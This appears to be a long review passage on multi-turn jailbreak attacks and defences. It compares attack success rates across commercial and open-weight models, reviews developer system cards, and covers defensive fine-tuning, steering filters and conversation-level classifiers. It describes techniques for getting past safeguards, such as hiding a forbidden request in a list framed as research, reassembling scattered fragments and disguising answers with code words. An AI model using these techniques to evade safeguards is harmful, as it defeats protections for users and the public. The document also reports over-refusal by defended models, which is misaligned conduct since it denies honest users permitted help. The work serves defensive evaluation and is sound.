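Crescendo achieved 30.8% of objectives on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and none in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different attacker models and objectives, so it is unclear from the numbers alone why the results differ.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if both estimate the same quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to running a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would make both survival rates more precise, but they would still measure different things.

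For multi-turn attacks, the evidence above implies that a report should state:

- the list of objectives, how many there were and how the researchers selected them
- the exact version of the target, its settings, and any system prompt or filters around it
- the attacker model, and whether it can read replies, edit the history or see the judge's scores
- the full budget, including turns, retries, restarts, parallel branches and total messages to the target, as well as any earlier search or training that produced the attack
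- the rule for ending a run, and whether the judge that guides the attacker also decides the final score
- what counts as success, including how the judge treats partial answers and harmful information inside a refusal
- the judge's model and prompt, with its precision and recall on human-labelled replies from the same target
- the success rate per attempt and per objective, the number of attempts, and the variation between repeated runs

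## Tests of commercial and open-weight models

Most of the success rates so far come from researchers who were introducing an attack and chose targets to show what it could do. A company choosing a model to build on needs to know how models compare under the same attack. One large study makes that comparison for closed models and another for open-weight models. Developers also publish their own tests, whose methods vary considerably.

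### Cisco's test of closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, grouped into 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells a product for protecting AI systems.

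Depending on the model, the single prompts succeeded in 2.19% to 64.91% of attempts and the multi-turn attacks in 7.89% to 88.30%.

| Target | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
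| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn attack success rates between 12.18% and 16.20%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same single-turn results, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, though a buyer who looked only at the single-turn results would have rejected it.

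The two tests used different material, so the change between the columns doesn't measure the effect of extra turns. Cisco's researchers built the single prompts from templates such as impersonation, light paraphrase and fake system prompts. The dialogues used five broader strategies and covered subjects ranging from murder to forest exploitation and branded content. The three Amazon models may be weak against the templates, which would explain why their rates fell. A cleaner comparison would also include each dialogue's objective as a single direct request.

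The success labels are also uncertain, because Conley and Chang took them from Cisco's dataset without rechecking them. They don't specify how much of the labelling people did, which model wrote the attacks, or how many turns it was allowed. Cisco's team also favoured prompts with high success rates, so the results come from a deliberately difficult test and don't measure the risk in ordinary use.

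### How precise the Cisco figures are

Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks. For a success rate p measured on n independent attacks, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.25 and n = 466, this gives a margin of about ±4 points. But the attacks are not independent, since they come from only about 97 conversations per model, with an average of 4.8 attacks in each. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, each one adds less information than an independent attack would. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of attacks per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A modest correlation of 0.3 widens the margin to almost ±6 points. If every attack in a conversation had the same outcome, the margin would be nearly ±9 points, because there would in effect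 be only 97 observations.

Even in that worst case, the largest findings are far outside the margin, including GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% and the difference between the two Grok settings. The order of the eight most resistant models, which lie between 7.89% and 16.20%, is much less certain. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their margins may understate the uncertainty, but they give small samples as the reason and don't mention the grouping.

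It is also unclear what Cisco counts as a conversation. Most harm categories have five attacks per model, and the study compares five strategies, so the five attacks may be one objective tried once with each strategy. In that case, the share of objectives achieved at least once would be higher than the rates in the table.

### Strategies and stronger attackers

Averaged over all 15 models, the five strategies had fairly similar success rates. Role-play had the highest, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation, which Cisco labels Crescendo, had the lowest, at 20.04%. The label refers to a type of dialogue and not necessarily to Microsoft's Crescendomation tool, so the result may not apply to that tool. Models differed much more than strategies did, with at least 79 percentage points between the most vulnerable and most resistant models for every strategy.

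These rates are probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. Cisco's attacks succeeded 13.53% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 24.68% on GPT-5.4, while SEMA-Auto, after training against each model, achieved more than half of its objectives on both. The rates aren't directly comparable because the objectives and judges differ. However, Haiku appeared more resistant than GPT-5.4 in Cisco's test and less resistant to SEMA-Auto, so which model is safer can depend on the attacker.

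Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts, content filters and other safeguards that surround a finished product. Cisco concludes in its summary that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", which is where its own products operate. The results show that these models need other protection, but the tests did not measure how well any filter, including Cisco's, would have stopped the attacks.

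The researchers also recommend that developers review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn success rates differ by more than 15 points, which would have flagged eight of these 15 models. They suggest that developers consider holding a release if the success rate for any of the worst prompt types rises by more than three points. This second rule is probably too sensitive. They chose three points because the widest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate was ±2.11 points, but that figure applies to all 2,006 prompts. For a single type with 100 prompts and a 30% success rate, the margin would be ±9 points, so chance alone could often block a release.

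### The Tempest replication

Cisco tested eight open-weight models for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) and found multi-turn attack success rates two to ten times as high as single-turn rates. The highest multi-turn rate was 92.78%, on Mistral Large-2.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reran Tempest, an attack that searches several branches of a dialogue at once, on ten open-weight models. It used the same 100 JailbreakBench requests on each model, which the paper describes as a test on 1,000 harmful behaviours. The attack kept up to six branches per request, with at most five turns in each, and stopped when the judge gave a reply the maximum score of 10.

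| Target | Parameters, in billions | Share of objectives achieved | Messages sent to the target per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 100% | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100% | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99% | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99% | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96% | 33.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 78% | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 73% | 79.7 |
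| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42% | 28.0 |

The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of the objectives for six of the ten models. The experiment took about 97,500 model calls and cost around $2,400, so an individual could afford an attack of this kind.

For some of these models, the attack's success had little to do with its use of multiple turns. On Mistral Large 3, the successful conversation was one message long for every objective. The average was 1.1 messages on Gemma 3 and 1.6 on DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. A common opening put the forbidden item in a list of harmless tasks and presented the whole list as research. These models seem to have weak defences against any well-worded request, and a single-prompt attack with a few attempts might have done almost as well.

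Attacks on the gpt-oss models took around 80 messages per objective, nearly 70 times as many as attacks on Mistral Large 3. Young sees the number of messages as a practical deterrent even where the attack eventually succeeds. It could deter attacks on a commercial service, whose operator might notice 80 suspicious messages, but it hardly deters attackers who can run the model on their own machines.

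The judging was not independent, because DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, scored the replies and was one of the targets. Young had Llama Guard 3 classify a sample of 500 conversations, and the two judges agreed on 78.8%. DeepSeek counted 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard passed, and Llama Guard counted 32 as harmful that DeepSeek passed. A judge that over-counts harmful replies inflates the success rate, so this tendency weakens the findings, although Young calls it conservative and argues that it strengthens them. If Llama Guard was right every time, the rate on that sample was about eight points too high, but Llama Guard makes many mistakes of its own, so the true error could be smaller or larger. DeepSeek also counted replies that supplied the requested text with a disclaimer, such as a defamatory article labelled as fiction.

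### Model size

Young found no significant relationship between a model's number of parameters and the attack success rate. The correlation was −0.12, where −1 would mean that larger models were always more resistant. The smallest model, Gemma 3, and one of the largest, Mistral Large 3, both failed on every objective.

With only ten models, a correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.55, so these results don't rule out a real effect of model size. The models also come from eight developers, who presumably differ in how much safety training they do, and this could hide an effect of size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a fairer comparison. The larger is more than five times the size of the smaller, but their success rates differ by only five percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 100 objectives.

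Cisco found a similar pattern. Multi-turn attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4 about twice as often as on GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller and cheaper versions. Conley and Chang don't explain why. A more capable model may be better at following an indirect request through to a usable answer, but OpenAI may also have trained the models differently. Either way, developers can't assume that a larger model will be more resistant.

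### Reasoning mode

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and customers can often switch this on or off. Both studies found much lower attack success rates with reasoning. On Grok 4.1 Fast, Conley and Chang measured a multi-turn success rate of 88.30% without reasoning and 43.47% with it. The single-turn rate fell too, but only from 34.15% to 23.98%. In Young's tests, Tempest achieved 97% of objectives on Kimi K2 and 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking.

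The Grok comparison is the better of the two because, according to Conley and Chang, it changes only one setting. Moonshot, the developer of the two Kimi models, released them as separate models, and Kimi K2 Thinking had further training that could have affected its refusals. Young nevertheless describes them as sharing an architecture, parameters and training data, and differing only in their mode of inference.

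Tempest also sent fewer messages to Kimi K2 Thinking than to some other resistant models. It averaged 28 messages per objective, compared with 80 for gpt-oss-20b, even though it failed on 58 objectives with Kimi K2 Thinking and only 22 with gpt-oss-20b. Tempest drops branches that score badly, so its attack may end early when a model refuses flatly. A more persistent attacker might have achieved a success rate above 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking.

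OpenAI says its reasoning models can apply safety guidelines before answering and so resist attempts to get round them. Young similarly suggests that extra reasoning lets a model recognise a deceptive framing. Neither study examined the reasoning itself, so these explanations remain guesses. A model that considers the whole conversation before answering might plausibly notice where the questions are leading, which could explain why reasoning helped Grok more against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts.

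Other work has found that reasoning can make models less safe. Young cites one study in which reasoning models became safer when researchers turned reasoning off, and another in which attackers imitated a model's visible reasoning and cut its refusal rate from 98% to below 2%. Young thinks the type of attack explains the disagreement. Reasoning may help a model resist ordinary persuasion but give attackers who can see or forge it a new weakness to exploit. That fits the evidence, but none of the studies discussed here tested both kinds of attack on the same pair of models.

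Reasoning is a partial defence at best. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on still had the third-highest multi-turn attack success rate in Cisco's study. But reasoning has a large enough effect that developers should publish results with it on and off, as Conley and Chang recommend, because a customer who turns it off to save time or money may not realise that refusals become less reliable.

### What developers publish

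When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card, which describes the model's tests and limitations. The cards differ in whether they cover multi-turn attacks and in how much detail they disclose.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test that uses a fixed set of single-turn templates. It measures whether the templates get the model to answer requests it had refused. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version for red-teaming. Given how far Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate rose above its single-turn rate, a single-turn test alone could miss most of the risk, though Grok 4.20 is a newer model and may behave differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results as changes from an earlier model. A reader can learn from such figures whether the model improved, but not how often it fails.

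Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, summarises Mythos 5.1's multi-turn performance as about level with that of Mythos 5. On single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour in line with that of the previous Opus model, although its replies in some harm-reduction conversations were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. These summaries don't specify whether a live attacker or a fixed script supplied the user's messages.

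The benefit from claude.ai's instructions affects how Cisco's results should be interpreted. A developer who calls a Claude model through the API without a system prompt is closer to the conditions Conley and Chang tested than someone using Anthropic's app.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most informative of these tests. OpenAI ran two kinds of jailbreak test with its production safeguards switched off. In the first, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. In the second, live attackers read each reply and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the second result as the defender's success rate for a given number of attempts. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt, so the rate cannot rise as the number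 of attempts grows.

This measure is one minus the attack success rate per objective, and publishing it for a range of budgets avoids the ambiguity of a single figure. But outsiders can't reproduce the test because OpenAI's attackers are internal. In the card's text, OpenAI also doesn't state how many turns each attack could take or how it checked the judge. OpenAI found that Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models against these live attackers, which were quite different from the ones used in training.

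OpenAI also uses live simulated users for conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's replies that follow policy, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 99% of replies comply and failures are independent, a 30-reply conversation has a 26% chance of containing at least one violation.

| Test | Source of the user's messages | How the result is reported |
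|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang | Live attacker | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Young | Live attacker that searches several branches | Share of objectives achieved |
| xAI, jailbreak templates | Fixed, single-turn | Effect on requests the model previously refused |
| Anthropic, multi-turn tests | Not specified in the summaries | Comparison with earlier models |
| OpenAI, static jailbreaks | Fixed set written by attacker models | Share of attacks refused |
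| OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | Live attackers | Defender's success by number of attempts |
| OpenAI, mental health | Live simulated users | Share of replies that follow policy |

Outside evidence supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. In the SEMA-Auto experiments, both the trained attacker and Crescendo did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker who can train against Astra still succeeds on more than a third of objectives at the first attempt.

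Government evaluators also test models before or around release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade to the 5.1 models. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists this work under the alignment part of the system card, so it probably concerns the model's own conduct more than its resistance to jailbreaks.

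## Training models on multi-turn attacks

Developers can use automated attacks to generate training data as well as to test their models. They run the attacks, find the harmful replies, replace them with safe ones and fine-tune the model on the corrected dialogues. Because the protection is in the weights, it remains when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, although they can remove it by fine-tuning the model again.

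A model trained on multi-turn attacks may learn to recognise only the style of the attacks used in training. One way to check is to test it on attacks that were left out of training. A harder test is to train an attacker against the finished model.

### XGuard-Train

Rahman and colleagues built the dataset XGuard-Train with X-Teaming, their system of attacker agents. They took 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories from an existing collection and generated 30,000 attack dialogues, which average about five turns. Where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. The training examples therefore include dialogues in which the model answers the early questions and refuses a later one. SafeMTData, an earlier dataset built from ActorAttack's scripted dialogues, is about a twentieth of the size.

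X-Teaming fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three datasets: ordinary instruction data, the same data mixed with SafeMTData, and the same data mixed with 14,000 XGuard-Train dialogues. The table shows the share of harmful objectives each attack achieved against the resulting models.

| Model and training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary data only | 80.5% | 44.0% |
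| Llama, with SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama, with XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen, ordinary data only | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen, with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen, with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that produced it. XGuard-Train also more than halved ActorAttack's success on Llama, but on Qwen it changed it by only three points, or about five objectives.

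The Llama results depend heavily on the attacker's budget. Rahman and colleagues also ran X-Teaming with up to 50 plans of ten turns each, and the attack succeeded on 52.2% of objectives against the model trained with XGuard-Train and 93.7% against the one trained with SafeMTData. Their claim of a 28.3% improvement over SafeMTData uses the lower figures, and is the relative drop in the average success rate of the two attacks, from 29.0% with SafeMTData to 20.8% with XGuard-Train.

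Training on XGuard-Train did little harm to the models' general abilities. Llama's scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and science stayed level or rose slightly. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fell from 70% to 63%. Training on SafeMTData lowered it to 33%, but that larger drop may be due to a fault in the run. When He et al. later fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on SafeMTData, its score fell only from 86.5% to 81.0%.

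The effect on over-refusal is less clear. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that sound dangerous, the error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% for Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% for Qwen. This rate appears to count both refusals of safe questions and answers to unsafe ones, so it doesn't measure over-refusal alone.

### TRACE: choosing which turns to train on

XGuard-Train corrects harmful replies. He et al. also wanted to correct the earlier, harmless-looking replies that made the harmful ones possible. They found these using the test from their attack method, TRACE. The test deletes one earlier exchange at a time.

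They ran the trained attacker on 5,000 harmful requests and obtained 4,464 successful dialogues, then sorted the important turns into two groups:

- **Direct-harm turns**, 4,777 in all, are those with a harmful reply, including the last turn of every dialogue. A rewriting model replaced the reply with a refusal or a safe alternative.
- **Latent-risk turns**, 2,248 in all, have a harmless reply that the attack nevertheless needed. The rewritten reply still answers the question, but limits its scope and warns about misuse.

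This gave about 7,000 pairs of replies to the same conversation, with the rewritten reply y⁺ preferred to the original y⁻. He and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average of:

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a reply, given the conversation so far, π_ref is the same probability before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the original reply.

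The results below are the share of objectives each attack achieved against Qwen2.5-7B. MUSE-A is a multi-turn attack that searches for promising dialogues, and MUSE-D is a defence trained on what it finds.

| Safety training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE attacker | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 81.0% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 82.5% |
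| TRACE, direct-harm turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 83.5% |
| TRACE, both groups | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 84.5% |

TRACE did well against the two attacks not used in its training, and even beat MUSE-D against MUSE-A. SafeMTData transferred better here than in Rahman and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the attackers here had only one attempt of up to five turns. But SafeMTData raised the success rate of adversarial single prompts from 36.4% to 41.8%, while TRACE cut it to 7.7%.

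The evidence that latent-risk turns help is weak. Adding these turns reduced total successes across the three attacks from 46 to 43, with 159 objectives per attack, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Most of TRACE's protection seems to come from the direct-harm pairs. He and colleagues conclude from general ability benchmarks that their method avoids unnecessary refusals, but they list no test of over-refusal.

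### MTSA: repeated attack and defence

When a target is trained on a fixed dataset of attacks, the attacker cannot adapt to the defence. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacker and a target together for three rounds. In each round the attacker held dialogues of up to five turns on 600 harmful objectives, and both models then learned from the results. The target also trained on 1,000 harmless prompts per round, so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

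The method judges a reply by where the conversation goes next. From the same point in a dialogue, it samples two possible replies, r and r′, and continues each dialogue to the end. A reward model then gives the endings scores R and R′ for safety and helpfulness. The target's training loss is:

[(1/η)(log(π_new(r)/π_old(r)) − log(π_new(r′)/π_old(r′))) − (R − R′)]²

If the dialogue that follows r ends better, the loss pushes the model towards r, and the strength of the push depends on how much better it ends. A harmless-looking reply can therefore get a low score if it tends to lead to a harmful one. The number η controls how far the model can move in one round.

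On the open-weight model Zephyr-7B, the final attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% before the training to 23.5% after it. Success rates also fell for attacks not used in the training, from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for Red Queen, which hides the attacker's aim behind a story about preventing harm.

Guo and colleagues report conflicting results on over-refusal. The XSTest score, where lower is better, improved from 0.283 to 0.231, but false refusals increased by 5.62%.

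### Steering a dialogue at run time

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, leave the target's weights alone and place a small predictor in front of it. The predictor doesn't need the target's internal activity, so it can protect closed models. It works as follows:

1. A text-embedding model turns the user's message at turn k into a list of numbers, u_k, that represents its meaning.
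2. A small neural network updates a summary of the conversation, x_k = f(x_(k−1), u_k). The researchers trained it on recorded dialogues, so that a second network could predict the meaning of the target's next reply from this summary.
3. Before the target sees the new message, a safety predictor computes h(x_(k−1), u_k), the probability that the reply will be unsafe minus the probability of the likeliest safe score.
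4. If h reaches −η, the system blocks the message. Otherwise the target answers as usual. A larger safety margin η blocks more messages.

The approach borrows from control engineering, where a "barrier function" keeps a machine inside a safe region. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if no possible next message would push the predictor's output over the limit. Nobody can check every possible message, so they assume during training that the messages in the recorded attacks are the worst ones. The guarantee depends on that assumption and on the predictor's accuracy.

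The filter cut ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5%, and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26.0%. Crescendo may be harder to stop because it builds up harmful content in the target's replies, while the summary, as the equations define it, includes only the user's messages. The filter also lowered GPT-4o's helpfulness from 9.35 to 8.77 out of 10 and raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 0.4% to 2.6%.

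The predictor's scores for acceptable and blocked messages can be very close. In one published example, it gave two acceptable messages scores of about −0.001 and blocked a later request for the harmful content at 0.0002.

### Seven attacks on the same model

These studies used different targets, budgets and judges. Zhang and colleagues found that such differences can change the ranking of the attacks they compared. Their benchmark also supports defences, but the published experiments test only attacks.

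Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, offer a better comparison because they tested several defences on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 120 objectives. Their defence is unrelated to He and colleagues' method of the same name. Before each reply, their model lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and chooses to answer, answer cautiously or refuse. They trained it on dialogues from five attacks and on honest conversations. The comparison also includes their rebuilt version of the XGuard-Train model and the steering filter.

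| Attack | No defence | XGuard-Train | Steering | Miah and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 58.3% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 79.2% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 37.5% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
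| Harmless prompts fully answered | 93.2% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 93.0% |

XGuard-Train helped against every attack, including six it was not built from. Its protection was fairly poor against X-Teaming, which it was built from, so familiarity with an attack is not the only factor in how well a model resists it. The steering filter nearly stopped ActorAttack and ICON, which wraps requests in an authoritative setting, but did little against Foot-in-the-Door or X-Teaming.

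Miah and colleagues trained their model on five of the seven attacks. The other two, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, each succeeded against it about 20% of the time. Its advantage over the other models comes partly from its wider training set.

### Attackers that train against the defended model

Most of these attacks adapt during a conversation but were not trained against the defended model. Such training can make an attack much more successful. Park and colleagues' attacker rarely succeeded on gpt-oss-20b after training against Llama, but usually succeeded within three attempts after training against gpt-oss-20b itself.

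Guo and colleagues came closest to running this test, because their attacker kept learning as the target improved. But both models updated at the end of each round, so the final attacker had trained only on dialogues with the previous version of the target. The 23.5% success rate measures how well that attacker worked against the final version, and another round of attacker training might have raised the rate.

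He et al. did not retrain their attacker on the defended model. The 9.4% attack success rate is weak evidence for the defence, because the same kind of attack supplied its training data. Retraining would have taken little compute, as they report that training an attacker against Qwen2.5-7B takes about four hours on four GPUs.

Rahman and colleagues' comparison uses X-Teaming and ActorAttack, neither of which trains on its target. Miah and colleagues also used existing attacks, and warn that someone who knew their list of manipulation signs could write messages that avoid them. They separately tested a single-prompt attack that develops its own strategies, and its success rate against their model rose from 11.7% with three attempts to 38.3% with ten. The steering results above also come from existing attacks, so they don't show how well the filter would work against an attacker rewarded for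 getting past it.

A retrained attacker's failure would be only moderate evidence that a model is safe, because a better training method may succeed. For example, SEMA-Auto did far better than He and colleagues' attack method when both were trained against GPT-6 Astra.

### When to begin refusing

In the Crescendo paper's profanity example, refusing the opening questions about the history of swearing would stop the attack early but also turn away people who are curious about language. Refusing only the final request for a profane paragraph is enough, because the earlier answers are harmless. Waiting is riskier when the attacker wants technical instructions, because the earlier replies may already have supplied most of what they need.

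Training on SafeMTData teaches a model to refuse at the first turn where it would begin to produce harmful content. *One Turn Too Late* instead proposes stepping in at the earliest turn where the planned reply would make the whole conversation sufficient for harmful action. This would catch a harmless-looking reply that supplies the last missing piece, but it requires the system to examine the reply before the user sees it.

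Models can also be trained to answer cautiously, as a middle option between answering normally and refusing. He and colleagues use cautious answers for latent-risk turns, and Miah and colleagues use them for conversations that are heading towards harm. During attacks, Miah and colleagues' model answered normally in 97% of first turns and refused in 76% of seventh turns. They also trained it on 600 honest conversations that move step by step towards a sensitive but acceptable question, so that escalation alone would not trigger a refusal.

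Without such examples, safety training can make a model less helpful to honest users. STAIR, an earlier defence that trains a model to reason about safety, had the lowest average attack success rate of the rival defences in Miah and colleagues' comparison, at 31.4%. But it fully answered only 44.1% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless prompts that sound risky, compared with 93.2% for the undefended model. The rebuilt XGuard-Train model fully answered about ten percentage points fewer than the undefended model, so it refused or only partly answered roughly 200 more prompts.

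These figures also may not capture the main harm of early refusal, because PHTest and XSTest consist of single prompts. A nurse learning about overdoses or a novelist planning a fictional crime may ask increasingly specific questions over many turns, much as an attacker would. Miah and colleagues found that their model flagged almost nothing in benign multi-turn conversations, but this was an easy test if those conversations resembled the everyday dialogues that made up most of its benign training data. A better test would measure how many long, honest conversations on sensitive subjects the model cuts short.

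## Classifiers that read the whole conversation

Instead of retraining the model, a developer can run a separate classifier beside it and block whatever the classifier labels harmful. The simplest version checks each message on its own, and a gradual attack gets past it easily. For example, a user might ask for a history of swearing, then for the rudest words of each century, and then write "now put that in a list". The first two messages are harmless, and judging the third requires the model's previous reply, which the filter doesn't receive.

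A filter on the model's replies does better here because the finished list contains the words. But it can fail when a reply makes sense only alongside the question, or when the attacker spreads the information over several replies that each look harmless. The opening message is usually little help. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, found that over 70% of multi-turn attacks gave their defence no reason to refuse before the second turn.

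An ordinary filter can still miss multi-turn attacks when it sees the whole conversation. *One Turn Too Late* tested Llama Guard 3 on dialogues that collect dangerous technical information piece by piece. The classifier received the full dialogue and the model's planned reply, and still missed 99.8% of the harmful dialogues. When another model summarised the dialogue for it first, it missed 99.0%. Llama Guard was trained to recognise harmful content, and these dialogues contain little that is openly harmful at any one point.

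### What Anthropic's earlier classifiers missed

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that reads only the user's input and one that reads only the model's output as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a document that sets out which kinds of content to forbid and which to allow.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker breaks a forbidden question into fragments, scatters them through something harmless such as a long piece of code, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the text the output filter checks appears to be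 about flavorings.

Unlike gradual escalation, both tricks can fit into a single message. But they exploit the same gap, because only a classifier that reads the question and the answer together can detect the harm.

The tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

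### From one classifier to a cascade

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation. It assesses the user's prompt, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, so it can stop a reply midway. Anthropic reused its input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, without special training for the new task. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers.

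To reduce computation, the researchers split the work into two stages. A classifier about a third the size of the main one reads everything and refers suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the main one. The first stage doesn't block anything itself, so its false alarms use extra computing time but don't inconvenience users.

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost. Given its size, it costs about 0.33 units per exchange if the large classifier costs 1. The small one reads every exchange and the large one reads a tenth of them, which adds 0.1 for a total of 0.43. The best way to save more money was therefore to find a cheaper first stage.

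### Using the model's own activations

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses the activations that the target model computes anyway while it writes. At each token t, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up:

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

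Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about the history of swearing, and only one goes on to include a profane paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

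The researchers avoid this by averaging the raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives z_t, and then weighting the error at each token by:

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

The sum runs over all scored tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. With τ = 1 and three scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last gets 99.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with little penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same rule heavily penalises a confident alarm, which makes sense because a single alarm ends the reply.

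On a set of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two of them. In the production system, the probe refers about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the final score uses both:

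z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

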